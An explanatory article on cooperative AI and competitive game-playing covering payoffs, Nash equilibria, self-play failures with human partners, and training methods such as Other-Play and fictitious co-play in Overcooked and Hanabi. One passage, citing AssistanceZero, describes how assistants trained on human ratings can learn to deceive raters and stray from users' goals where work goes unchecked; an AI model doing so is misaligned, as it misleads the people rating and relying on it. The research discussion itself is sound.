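# Cooperative AI and competitive game-playing: trust, autonomy and conflicts of interest between people and software agents

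## What does it mean for people and software agents to share a goal?

Cooperative AI is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies how people and machines can achieve results together that leave all of them better off. Research on competitive game-playing is older and aims to build programs that defeat their opponents. Both borrow their vocabulary from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what several parties do. A "game" can be any situation that involves such decisions, such as two drivers meeting at a narrow bridge or a manager using software that answers her email. In these terms, whether two parties share a goal depends on how one party's gains relate to the other's.

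### Agents, payoffs and policies

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) defines an agent as anything that receives information about its surroundings and chooses actions that change them, which includes both people and programs. An agent's payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for that agent. In machine learning, the payoff is usually the sum of the rewards the agent receives after individual actions, and the agent tries to maximize this total. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, which specifies either one action for each situation or a probability for each possible action.

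In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy by trial and error. It starts by acting at random, collects rewards, and shifts towards the actions that brought high totals. Albrecht and colleagues illustrate this with three robots that gather apples on a grid. Every robot and apple has a skill level, and robots can pick an apple only if they stand next to it and their levels add up to at least the apple's. Each robot has six possible actions, so a single program controlling all three would have to choose among 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations at every step. This is one reason for making each robot a separate agent, although the three policies then have to work together.

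How fully the three robots share a goal depends on how they are rewarded, even if the grid stays the same. If all three get a point whenever any of them picks an apple, they share a goal completely. If only the robots that pick an apple get a point, each has a reason to reach the easy apples first, though it still needs the others for the heavy ones.

Because results depend on everyone's choices, how good a policy is depends on the other participants' policies. A best response is the policy that does best given how the others behave. Keeping left, for example, is a best response to British traffic. When every participant's policy is a best response to the others', nobody can gain by changing alone, and game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. Developers often train an agent by having it practise with copies of itself, a method known as self-play. In a contest, the copies learn to exploit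 each other's weaknesses and so learn to correct their own. However, agents that have practised only with their copies often make poor partners for people.

### From common interest to conflict

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) arranges games by how far the participants' payoffs agree. At one end are common-interest games, where whatever raises one participant's payoff raises everyone's. Two people carrying a sofa up a staircase are close to this, since they succeed or fail together. At the other end are games of pure conflicting interest, where the payoffs always move in opposite directions, though not necessarily by equal amounts. These include zero-sum games, such as a bet between friends, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Mixed-motive games cover the broad range in between. For example, the buyer and seller of a used car both want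 a sale but want different prices.

Albrecht and colleagues give a simple example of each kind. In their coordination game, two players choose A or B without consulting each other, and both get 10 if their choices match and nothing if they don't. Rock-paper-scissors is zero-sum, since the winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1. The Prisoner's Dilemma lies between these two. If both players cooperate, each gets −1, and if both defect, each gets −3. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −5. Defecting is therefore better whatever the other player does (0 beats −1, and −3 beats −5), but two players who reason this way get −3 each when they could have got −1 each by cooperating.

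Players in a coordination game have no conflict of interest, but they can still fail to coordinate. "Both choose A" and "both choose B" are equally good outcomes, so the players need a convention, which is one of several equally good ways of coordinating that works only if both partners use it.

### Why researchers preferred contests

Two-player contests appeal to researchers because they produce a winner, and it is hard to dispute the success of a program that has beaten the champion. The field's most famous results up to 2019 all came from two-player contests in chess, Go, poker and the war-strategy video game StarCraft II.

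The mathematics is also unusually kind. Write $R_1$ for the first player's payoff; the second player's is then $-R_1$. The first player can look for the policy that maximises the payoff it is sure of against the most damaging opponent:

$$v = \max_{\pi_1} \min_{\pi_2} \mathbb{E}[R_1]$$

A minimax policy maximises the average payoff a player can guarantee against any opponent. Dafoe and colleagues note that in two-player zero-sum games, the minimax solution coincides with the Nash equilibrium, and a linear program, a standard optimisation method, can compute it in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the game. The full table of a game such as chess is far too large to write down, so researchers still needed search and learning, but they knew what solution they were approximating. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks each move with probability one third averages zero against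 any opponent, even one who knows the policy.

The equilibria of a zero-sum game are also interchangeable. If one player uses its strategy from one equilibrium and the opponent uses its strategy from another, the two strategies still form an equilibrium with the same value. A program can therefore prepare without knowing who its opponent will be.

In the coordination game, if one player follows the plan "both choose A" and the other follows "both choose B", they score nothing. A player who tosses a coin is guaranteed an average of 5 whatever the partner does, but two players with a common convention get 10, so the cautious policy gives up half of the available score. The properties that make contests tractable are largely absent when the other party is a partner, so a player also needs information about that particular partner.

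### The case for turning to cooperation

In 2020, Dafoe and colleagues proposed "Cooperative AI" as the name of a field, which they define as AI research that tries to help individuals, human or machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare. They argue that agents cannot learn to cooperate by playing two-player zero-sum games, because these games give them nothing to cooperate on. To cooperate, they write, participants need to understand one another's aims and likely behaviour, communicate, make commitments that others can believe, and have institutions, from driving conventions to courts, that hold arrangements in place. They add that the same skills can be used to exclude or coerce.

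Pure conflict is rare even in the smallest games, which have two players with two choices each. If each player ranks the four possible outcomes from worst to best, there are 144 distinct games. Each player has 24 possible rankings, which makes 576 tables, but swapping a table's rows or columns doesn't change the game, so the tables fall into groups of four. One player's ranking is the exact reverse of the other's in only six of these games, and in the other 138 the players have some interest in common. Pure conflict is rarer still with three players, since two of them will usually have something to gain by joining forces.

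The count is weaker evidence than it looks. Only six of the 144 games are pure common interest, so if rarity justified neglecting a kind of game, it would equally justify neglecting the fully cooperative ones. The count also leaves out ties. According to *Integrating Strategic Properties with Social Perspectives* (2025), a classification by psychologists at the University of Haifa, there are 726 rank-ordered two-by-two games once players may be indifferent between outcomes. Only 78 of them have no ties, and these are the same games as the 144, with mirror-image pairs counted once. A list of possible games also doesn't show how often people find themselves in each. Dafoe and colleagues present the rarity of pure conflict in the real world as a belief, which is plausible given how much of life resembles the used-car sale.

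Dafoe and colleagues' other evidence comes from citations. They used keywords such as "chess", "social dilemma" and "coalitional" to sort papers on multi-agent problems by the kind of interest at stake. Around 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers were to work on conflicting interests, compared with 2% in economics papers and 4% in other multi-agent papers. Keywords are a rough proxy, as Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge, and even 15% is a minority, but the share in machine learning was at least two and a half times that in the other fields.

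In 2021, Dafoe and five co-authors brought the argument to a wider audience in *Cooperative AI*, a commentary in *Nature*. They wrote that self-driving vehicles were mastering the physical world but were still novices at coordinating with other cars and pedestrians. The commentary's strongest claim, as summarized in *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature about the need for cooperative AI* (Cheriton School of Computer Science, 2021), is that progress elsewhere in AI will probably not produce cooperative skill as a side effect, so researchers have to pursue it directly. Testing this prediction requires experiments that pair agents with real partners, since neither the citation counts nor the 144 games test it directly.

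The balance of research has since shifted. Dafoe and colleagues already saw a turn towards common-interest games such as Hanabi, a card game in which all players share one score, and Overcooked, a video game in which players run a kitchen together. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026) reports that the field's standard tests are mostly either fully cooperative or strictly competitive. Mixed motives are covered less systematically, although they are present in supply chains, joint ventures and licensing deals. *Cooperate to Compete* (2026) tries to fill part of this gap with a game of territorial conquest in which rivals negotiate as they fight. Its experiments include more than 1,100 games, some played by one person and three AI players.

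### Vertical and horizontal cooperation

A person who hands work to an agent is its principal. Dafoe and colleagues call coordination between a principal and an agent "vertical" because the person's preferences have priority and the agent is there to serve them. "Horizontal" coordination takes place among several principals whose preferences all count. Suppose two managers each have an email assistant, and the assistants arrange a meeting. Each assistant coordinates vertically with its own manager. The negotiation over whether to meet at eight or at four is horizontal, as it would be if the managers did it themselves.

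Dafoe and colleagues centre their field on the horizontal side, with its problems of bargaining, credible communication and trust. They assign the vertical side mostly to research on human-machine interaction and on alignment, the attempt to give a machine the preferences its principal intends. They write that when alignment succeeds, the person and the machine have a pure common interest. If the agent has the preferences the person meant it to have, it also prefers whatever is better for the person, so the two never disagree about which outcome is better.

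An aligned assistant shares its user's goal more or less by definition, but whether an actual assistant is aligned is a separate question. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons for doubt. Developers commonly train assistants by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the assistant's responses and training makes highly rated responses more likely. High ratings reflect benefit to the user only as long as raters can tell good work from bad. Raters can be fooled, which gives the assistant an incentive to deceive them. Training on single responses also discourages the assistant from asking what the user meant, because a clarifying question seldom looks like a finished answer. An assistant trained this way may share its user's goal most of the time but depart from it exactly where the user can't check its work, so a test of common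 interest has to look at those cases.

Laidlaw and colleagues propose to build the common interest in from the start, by means of an assistance game. A person and an assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but the reward depends on a parameter θ that only the person knows at first. For a person's policy $\pi_H$ and an assistant's policy $\pi_R$, the score of the pair is

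$$J(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the environment at step $t$, $a^H_t$ and $a^R_t$ are the actions of the person and the assistant, and γ is a discount, at most 1, on later rewards. Both share the same $J$. The assistant's best response is the policy that maximizes $J$ given how the person behaves. Flattering the person gains the assistant nothing, because its score depends on θ, not on anyone's opinion of its work.

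In Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments, θ is the plan of a house in the building game Minecraft, one of more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible plans. A correct block earns the pair a point and a wrong one loses a point, whoever placed it. An agent trained with proximal policy optimisation, a widely used learning method, easily built a house when it had the plan. When the plan was hidden, the first assistant they trained this way, working beside a simulated person, contributed about 0% of the finished house. According to them, the assistant's early guesses were mostly wrong and lost points, so it settled into building little or nothing. Its interests were identical to its partner's, but it was no help because it did not know what the partner was trying to build.

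*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a repeated version of the problem, again with one objective and unequal information. Under its algorithms, the person should change policy rarely and the assistant should adapt quickly. Both works take the shared objective as given, since the researchers wrote the common reward themselves. That is a fair way to study how an assistant can discover what a person wants, but it leaves open whether an assistant already in use has its user's goal.

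## Why does self-play training fail when the partner is a person?

Agents trained by self-play often ruin the result when they work with a person, even if they share that person's goal completely. Programs trained in the same way have beaten human experts at Go, so lack of practice with people can't be the whole explanation. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, proposed that the difference lies in the kind of game. An agent gains when an opponent plays worse than it expected, but when a partner does so, both of them lose.

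### Why an odd opponent does no harm

Take a two-player zero-sum game in which the agent has a minimax policy $\pi_1^*$, with a guaranteed average payoff of $v$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[R_1(\pi_1^*, \pi_2)] \ge v \quad \text{for every opponent policy } \pi_2$$

A beginner, or an expert with a strange style, may let the agent score more than $v$ but can't make it score less. If self-play converges in such a game, it reaches an equilibrium and therefore a minimax policy. A Go program only approximates this policy, so it may still have weaknesses.

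Carroll and colleagues illustrate the contrast with two small games in which the agent moves first and the person second. In the competitive game, the agent goes right, expecting a competent opponent to hold it to 3, but the opponent blunders and the agent gets 7. In the shared-payoff game, the agent goes left because a competent partner would then secure 8 for both, but the partner blunders and both get 1, the worst result available. The agent overestimated the person in both games, but this hurt its score only in the second.

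Matching pennies shows how little a contest can require an agent to know about the other side. Two players each show heads or tails, and the agent wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. Suppose the agent shows each side half the time and the opponent shows heads with probability $q$. The agent's average payoff is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,[q - (1-q)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,[(1-q) - q] = 0$$

The $q$ cancels out, so the even mix averages 0 against every opponent. An agent that knew its opponent showed heads 80% of the time could average 0.6 by always showing heads. The agent with the even mix misses those extra winnings, but its average never falls below 0.

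### A partner who might go right

The agent and a person now play the earlier coordination game, with left and right in place of A and B. Each still gets 10 for a match and 0 for a mismatch, but the agent also has a safe action that gives each of them 6 whatever the person does.

In self-play, a copy of the agent takes the person's place, and training searches for the pair of policies with the highest joint score. The pair scores 10 if both choose left or both choose right. The rules favour neither option, so which one the copies settle on depends on accidents of training, such as the random numbers it started from. If they settle on left, the agent earns 10 in every round with its copy, and a developer who tests it only that way will see a perfect score.

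With a person who picks each side half the time, the same agent earns 10 in half the rounds and nothing in the rest, an average of 5. An agent with an accurate model of this person would play safe and earn 6, because left and right are worth only 5 each. If the person goes left with probability $q$, then left is worth $10q$, right is worth $10(1-q)$ and the safe action is worth 6. Playing safe is therefore best only when the person picks their more frequent side less than 60% of the time. Above 60%, the agent earns more by choosing that side too.

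| How often the person goes left | Self-play agent (always left) | Agent that knows the person's habit |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 10 (goes left) |
| 70% | 7 | 7 (goes left) |
| 50% | 5 | 6 (plays safe) |
| 20% | 2 | 8 (goes right) |
| 0% | 0 | 10 (goes right) |

The self-play agent gets nothing when paired with the person in the bottom row, even though that person is perfectly predictable and has the same goal as the agent. The person isn't making a mistake by going right, since it is as good a convention as going left.

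The game does have a minimax policy, which is to play safe and collect 6. Self-play gives the agent no incentive to learn it, because two copies can get 10 together, though that score isn't guaranteed with other partners. But always playing safe gives up 4 points a round with anyone who reliably goes one way. To do better, the agent needs an estimate of $q$, and a bad estimate can be worse than none. If the agent believes that the person usually goes right, and the person does so only 30% of the time, it will average 3 points a round instead of the 6 it would get by playing safe. People also change their behaviour. Someone who notices that the agent always goes left can start going left too, and then the self-play agent gets 10. Researchers have observed both effects in experiments.

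### Why agents trained apart disagree

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, attribute the failure to symmetries, which are relabellings that leave a game unchanged. In the example, swapping the words "left" and "right" would not change the rules. Copies that train together can learn to choose the same one of two equivalent options, but agents that train separately have no way of knowing which one the other chose.

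Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. If both strangers pick at random among the nine better levers, they match one time in nine and average about 0.11. If both pull the tenth because it is the only one that stands out, they get 0.9 every time. Self-play that aims for the best team score will never choose the tenth lever, since 0.9 is less than 1. In 30 training runs, the self-play agents scored 1.0 with their own partners and failed entirely with agents from other runs.

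People often break such ties with knowledge from outside the game. In a well-known puzzle, two friends who have lost each other in New York must guess where to meet. They can do better than chance because they associate the same few places with meeting. Hu and colleagues point out that this depends on a shared context that gives the options meaning. An agent trained only on simulated games, where the levers have no names, lacks that context.

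Researchers measure the problem by cross-play, pairing agents from separate training runs. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) measure how much agents' average score drops when they play with agents from other runs instead of their own training partners. They treat a large drop as a sign that the agents depend on arbitrary conventions, although experiments in Overcooked show that a drop can have another cause.

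### The Overcooked experiment

Carroll and colleagues tested their hypothesis in a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked. Two cooks on a small grid put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to the serving counter. Each soup they serve earns both cooks 20 points. At every step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or interact with whatever is in front of it. The agents' scores are for games of 400 steps.

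There are five kitchens. Cramped Room is so small that the cooks easily collide. In Asymmetric Advantages, one cook is better placed for filling pots and the other for serving. Coordination Ring has a loop that the cooks can walk in either direction. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can serve a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, the cooks do better if they pass onions across a counter, which isn't obvious at first.

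Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing together and kept between 12 and 17 games for each kitchen. They split the recordings into two sets and used each set to train a neural network to predict what a person would do in each situation, a method called behaviour cloning. One of the resulting models served as a practice partner during training, and the other, called the human proxy, stood in for people in the tests so that agents met a partner they hadn't practised with.

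They compared four main kinds of agent. The first learned by self-play. The second learned by population-based training, in which three agents practised with one another and an altered copy of the best regularly replaced the worst. The third, the human-aware agent, used reinforcement learning while playing with the practice model, and in most kitchens it trained by self-play first. The fourth was the practice model itself, used as a plain imitator.

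The self-play and population-trained agents did very well when paired with themselves but much worse with the proxy, where they struggled to match even the imitator. The human-aware agent did considerably better with the proxy than both. A program that computed the best joint plan had the same trouble as the self-play agent, largely because it planned for a partner that moved as efficiently as possible. Using the practice model to predict the partner's moves instead didn't solve the problem, because the proxy didn't behave quite as the model predicted and the pair got stuck in loops. As in the left/right game, a model helped only if it was accurate enough.

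For their user study, Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks. Each person played all five kitchens with one of three agents (self-play, population-trained or human-aware). The human-aware agent scored highest in three kitchens and about the same as the better of the other two agents in the remaining two. The type of agent had a statistically significant effect on the score (F(2, 224) = 6.49, p < .01), and the human-aware agent did significantly better than the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population-trained one (p < .01).

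Carroll and colleagues note that real people showed the same pattern as the proxy, "though less strongly". They suspect this is because people adapt, which the proxy couldn't do. In Cramped Room, for example, the self-play agent kept taking one route to the serving counter even when a person was standing in the way, and people learned to keep clear of it. Such adaptation mostly helps agents that play rigidly, so it narrows the gap between them and the human-aware agent.

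The result with people also depends on which games one counts. Carroll and colleagues removed 41 games in which participants made no real attempt to cook and mostly watched the agent or got in its way, perhaps to see what would break it. With those games included, the human-aware agent still beat the population-trained one, but its lead over self-play just missed statistical significance (p = .06). There are good reasons to leave such games out, but Carroll and colleagues decided to do so after looking at the data, so the comparison with self-play is less secure than it appears from the first set of figures.

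The explanation has some independent support. Carroll and colleagues tested how well each agent would have predicted the participants' actions. The self-play agents did poorly, while the models built from human recordings did reasonably well. The self-play agents' mistakes also looked like the result of wrong predictions about their partners. In Asymmetric Advantages, they had learned to use only the top pot, so an agent would wait for a person to collect soup from that pot while the person was filling the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, they usually acted as if everyone would walk the same way round, and kept colliding with people who didn't.

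### Clashing conventions or unfamiliar situations?

Carroll and colleagues considered another possible explanation. Human models behave more erratically than self-play agents, so an agent that trains with one encounters a wider range of situations. The agent might benefit from that variety rather than from the model's resemblance to people. They thought this unlikely, partly because population-based training, which is supposed to make agents more robust, hadn't solved the problem.

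Six years later, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) found in *OvercookedV2* that variety in training mattered a great deal. They trained ten self-play agents for each kitchen and paired them with one another. They then trained ten more, starting their practice games from situations that had come up when different agents played together. These agents still practised only with copies of themselves, so they had no chance to agree on conventions with the others.

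| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play, own partner | Ordinary self-play, strangers | Varied starting situations, strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 140 |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that most failures with strangers in Overcooked come from unfamiliar situations rather than incompatible conventions. If a partner puts a plate on an unusual counter, the agent may end up in a position it has never seen, and then it stands in a corner or repeatedly picks up and puts down the same onion. The evidence for this is strongest in the Forced Coordination layout, where varied practice almost removed the difference between scores with familiar partners and scores with strangers. In Coordination Ring, agents with varied practice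 still scored 71 points lower with strangers than the 269 they scored with their own copies.

These tests paired agents with other agents, and people may cause different problems. In Cramped Room, Gessler and colleagues' ordinary self-play agents lost only 2 points when paired with unfamiliar agents. But Carroll and colleagues found that, in the same layout, a human-aware agent did better with people than a self-play agent did. The two teams trained their agents differently, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that agents can share habits that people don't have.

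A toy game separates the two causes. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. A numbered bulb lights up, and whether its number is odd or even always reveals the animal. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the animal. He needs no agreement with Alice, because any bulb gives him the answer. But when Gessler and colleagues swap partners between pairs trained by self-play, the new pairs fail, because each Bob has practised only with the few bulbs his own Alice lit.

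Gessler and colleagues then built kitchens in which conventions do matter. In one, only one cook can see which recipe the other has to prepare. The informed cook can press a button that reveals the recipe, but this loses points, so self-play agents learn to signal without the button, for instance by placing a particular ingredient on the middle counter. These agents averaged 154 points with their own partners and −55 with strangers, who misread the signals and delivered the wrong dishes. Varied starting situations raised the score with strangers only to −17, because a cook can't learn from experience with kitchens what another pair has decided an onion on the counter should mean.

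### Hanabi, where every hint needs a convention

In the card game Hanabi, this difficulty is almost unavoidable. Two to five players work together to build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. Each player holds four or five cards and can see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. To give a hint, a player names a colour or a number and points out all the cards of that kind in another player's hand. Each hint uses up one of eight shared tokens, and the players can recover a token by discarding a card or completing a stack. The team loses one of its three lives when someone plays a card that doesn't fit. It scores a point for every card on the stacks, up to 25, but under the official rules it scores 0 if it loses all three lives.

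Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) proposed the card game Hanabi as a test for AI in *The Hanabi Challenge*. They calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints, which is too few to identify both the colour and the number of all 25 cards that the team wants to play. Hints therefore have to convey more than their literal content. If a teammate points out a single red card early in the game, most people will guess that they should play it, because the teammate would otherwise have little reason to mention it. Bard and colleagues observe that even beginners reason this way in their first game.

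Self-play agents also use arbitrary codes to convey more information with their hints. In one of Bard and colleagues' agents, a colour hint meant that the partner could probably discard their fourth card. In another, the colour named in the hint indicated which card to play. Each code works well when an agent plays with copies of itself. If the two agents play together, one may hint that a card is safe to discard and the other may try to play it, which can lose them a life.

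Bard and colleagues took ten separately trained agents of one type, added one of another type, and had every agent play 1,000 two-player games with each of the others. The agents averaged 20 points or more when playing with copies of themselves, but only slightly more than zero when playing with one another. The same happened in teams of four. The scoring rule exaggerates the drop, because a pair that loses its last life scores 0 even if it has already played a dozen cards correctly. Even so, most of the pairs misunderstood each other badly enough to lose all three lives.

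The second type of agent, Rainbow, however, learned nearly the same strategy in every self-play run. Bard and colleagues suspect this was partly because it remembered only the last action, which left few codes it could learn. Its strategy was also weaker, averaging 20.64 in two-player games, compared with 22.73 for the best agent of the other type.

Hu and colleagues later tested a self-play agent with 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. The agent had averaged 23.99 with a copy of itself and 20.99 with agents from other runs of the same training, so it already played well with agents it hadn't trained with. With people it averaged 9.15, even though the researchers let teams keep their points after losing all three lives, which happened in 85% of the games. The players' inexperience must explain some of the drop, but it can't easily explain all of it, because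 the same people averaged 15.75 with an agent the researchers had trained to avoid arbitrary codes.

### What has changed since 2019

Later training methods have improved on both of the 2019 results. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), for example, report strong results with human partners in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*. The Hanabi scores have changed most. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) trained agents by ordinary self-play but rewarded them more strongly for keeping their choices random while they learned. This raised the average score of four-player teams from 0.31 to 24.10 with partners they had not trained with, while their average with training partners fell slightly, from 24.59 to 24.34.

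The collapse that Bard and colleagues reported therefore came from both self-play itself and how researchers ran it. But Forkel and colleagues' teams included no people, and the success with strangers did not carry over to every game. In Yokai, another cooperative card game, separately trained agents came to agree only when the randomness was so high that they could no longer learn to play well.

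## Which training methods produce better partners for people?

Agents become better partners for people when they train with more than one partner, in more than one setting, or both. The most recent study with people supports doing both, but no study has compared all the leading methods.

The average score is $S(\pi_C, \pi_P; m)$ when an agent with policy $\pi_C$ works with a partner with policy $\pi_P$ in setting $m$, such as one Overcooked kitchen. Ordinary self-play trains the same policy in both roles in a fixed kitchen to maximize $S(\pi_C, \pi_C; m)$. The alternatives change the partner, the setting or both.

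| Method | Practice partner | Practice settings | Needed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural-cloning play | A model that imitates people | One | Recordings of people doing the task |
| Other-Play | A copy of the agent with shuffled labels | One | A list of the game's symmetries |
| Fictitious co-play | Many self-play agents of varying skill | One | A population of partners |
| Cross-environment cooperation | A copy of the agent | Very many | A generator of solvable tasks |
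| Cross-Environment Co-Play | Many self-play agents of varying skill | Very many | A population and a generator |

### Learning from recordings of people

The most direct remedy is to train the agent with an imitation of recorded human play, $\hat{\pi}_H$, as Carroll and colleagues did with their human-aware agent. Later researchers call this method behavioural-cloning play. The agent learns a best response to the imitation, which is the policy $\pi_C$ with the highest $S(\pi_C, \hat{\pi}_H; m)$. This works well if the next person plays much like the people in the recordings and the imitation stays realistic when the agent does something that nobody in the recordings did. A small set of recordings does little to ensure the second condition.

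The main drawback is the need for human data. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, recorded five games of 1,200 steps in each of the five standard kitchens. Like Carroll and colleagues, they split the recordings between a practice partner and a human proxy. They also had to give the imitation model hand-picked facts about the game, such as the contents of each pot, because learning from the screen image would have required many more recordings. A new task needs new recordings, and recording people can raise privacy concerns.

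### Removing arbitrary conventions

Other-Play, the method that Hu and colleagues proposed for meeting strangers, uses no recordings. It starts from the game's symmetries. Where ordinary self-play looks for the pair of policies that scores best together, Other-Play looks for the pair that scores best when the partner's policy has gone through a random relabelling:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi} \left[ J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)) \right]$$

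Here $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the two players' policies, $J$ is their average score, $\Phi$ is the set of symmetries, and $\phi$ is one picked at random. In the game with ten levers, any reshuffling of the nine 1-point levers is a symmetry. If the policy is "pull lever 3", the relabelled partner is equally likely to pull any of the nine. Relabelling never changes the policy "pull the 0.9-point lever", so that policy scores higher under the objective.

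In Hanabi, the symmetries are the permutations of the five colours. Before each practice game, the program shuffles the colours separately for each player, so one player's red may be the other's blue. A private code in which a red hint means "discard your fourth card" stops working, because the partner may see the hint as a different colour.

Hu and colleagues tested this with agents from separate training runs and with differently built networks. Other-Play raised the agents' average score with one another from 2.52 to 15.32, and their scores with their own training partners stayed near 24. Training the agents to also predict which cards were playable or safe to discard, without Other-Play, gave a slightly higher average of 17.65 with agents from other runs. Using both methods raised it to 22.07.

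With the 20 board-game players, the Other-Play agent lost all three lives in 45% of games, about half as often as the self-play agent. In each pair of participants, both played the same shuffled deck, one with each agent. The Other-Play agent scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on two and lost on three (p = .004). Hu and colleagues note that an earlier program, hand-written to suit human players, had averaged around 15 with people, so the Other-Play agent's 15.75 is a modest achievement.

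Other-Play requires someone to list the symmetries beforehand, which is easy for card colours and much harder for a kitchen or an office. It also discards labels that people use. A person facing a row of ten levers might well pull the first one because it is first, and an agent that ignores position can't anticipate this.

Some arbitrary codes also survive the shuffling. One of Hu and colleagues' agents used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", and permuting the colours doesn't change that rule. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) showed in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that the problem is general. Several policies can share the highest Other-Play score and still be incompatible, and the objective gives separate developers no way to settle on the same one. Treutlein and colleagues added a tie-breaking rule and proved the resulting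 method optimal for the problem as earlier work had posed it. They then rejected that way of posing the problem, because research on coordinating with strangers tries to avoid arbitrary tie-breaking.

### Practising with a varied population

Strouse and colleagues used another method, which they call fictitious co-play. In the first stage, they trained 32 agents separately by self-play. Each agent started from different random numbers, so the agents could arrive at different conventions. The researchers kept three versions of each agent: one from before any training, one from the point where it had reached half its final score, and the finished one. This gave them 96 partners, from complete beginners to experts, without any training beyond the 32 runs.

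In the second stage, a new agent learned a best response to the whole population $\mathcal{P}$:

$$J_{\text{FCP}}(\pi_C) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_P \sim \mathcal{P}} \left[ S(\pi_C, \pi_P; m) \right]$$

The partners no longer learned anything at this stage, so the new agent had to adjust to them.

Including unskilled partners in the training population mattered most. Fictitious co-play averaged 10.6 soups per game with the human proxy, but 4.7 when the training population contained only finished agents. The same change reduced its average with partners that acted at random from 8.6 to 1.0. Larger populations also helped, though there was little gain beyond 32 partners. With the proxy, agents averaged 8.4 soups after training with four partners, 10.6 with 32 and 10.8 with 128.

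Strouse and colleagues tested the agents with 114 participants recruited online. Each played 20 one-minute games with a changing sequence of agents and kitchens, and earned ten cents for every soup. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered more soups than teams with agents trained by self-play, by behavioural-cloning play, or in a population that learned together (p < .001 for each). Participants also preferred the fictitious co-play agent to every alternative, though only narrowly to behavioural-cloning play (p = .047). It used both cooking pots about equally, as people did, while the other agents mostly used one. It also blocked people less often. One participant wrote that some partners "seemed to know they needed to move around me".

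The comparison may understate what imitation can do, because Strouse and colleagues had fewer than half as many recorded games per kitchen as Carroll and colleagues. Behavioural-cloning play still outperformed self-play when paired with people (p < .001), and participants preferred it to the agents from the jointly trained population, although it delivered no more soups than those agents.

A varied population helps only if the agent has time to see what kind of partner it has. In Overcooked, an agent can watch its partner walk clockwise for a few steps and then do the same. In the lever game, each player moves only once. A population of self-play agents would be spread over the nine 1-point levers, and the best response to it is to guess the most popular one, which fails with most strangers. Hu and colleagues tried training populations for Hanabi and found that the agents still played badly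 with unfamiliar ones.

### Practising in many kitchens

An agent from fictitious co-play has met many partners but only one kitchen. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, reversed this. Their agent practised only with a copy of itself, but in a new kitchen each time:

$$J_{\text{CEC}}(\pi_C) = \sum_{m} \Pr(m) \, S(\pi_C, \pi_C; m)$$

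Here $\Pr(m)$ is the probability that a generator produces kitchen $m$. The generator takes the walls of one of the five standard kitchens, scatters pots, onions, plates and serving counters along them, rotates about half of the results and checks that soup can be made. It can make up to 1.16 × 10<sup>17</sup> kitchens. Jha and colleagues kept the five standard kitchens out of training to use them as tests.

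Training in varied environments is meant to keep agents from relying on rigid routines. An agent that trains in many kitchens can't depend on "walk to the third square from the left". It needs a rule that works in all of them, such as "take an onion to a pot that needs one", which is also easier for a partner to follow. Jha and colleagues illustrated this with a small game in which two players start on opposite sides of a grid and must go to different green squares. When the grid is fixed, self-play agents adopt a habit such as "red goes up, blue goes down" and fail with unfamiliar partners that have the opposite habit. When the squares and starting points changed from game to game, self-play agents scored 0.931 with unfamiliar partners on the original grid, which they had never seen, compared with 0.955 for an ideal partner.

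In Overcooked, the contrast was sharpest in 100 new kitchens, where agents trained with fictitious co-play or E3T scored zero. E3T is a variant of self-play in which one copy of the agent makes some of its moves at random and a second network learns to guess the partner's next action. Both methods had trained their agents in one kitchen at a time.

Eighty people then played games of 200 steps, 40 in the Counter Circuit kitchen and 40 in Coordination Ring. The cross-environment agent had not trained in the test kitchen, but it scored higher (p < .001) than the fictitious co-play agents, which had. E3T, which had also trained there, scored highest.

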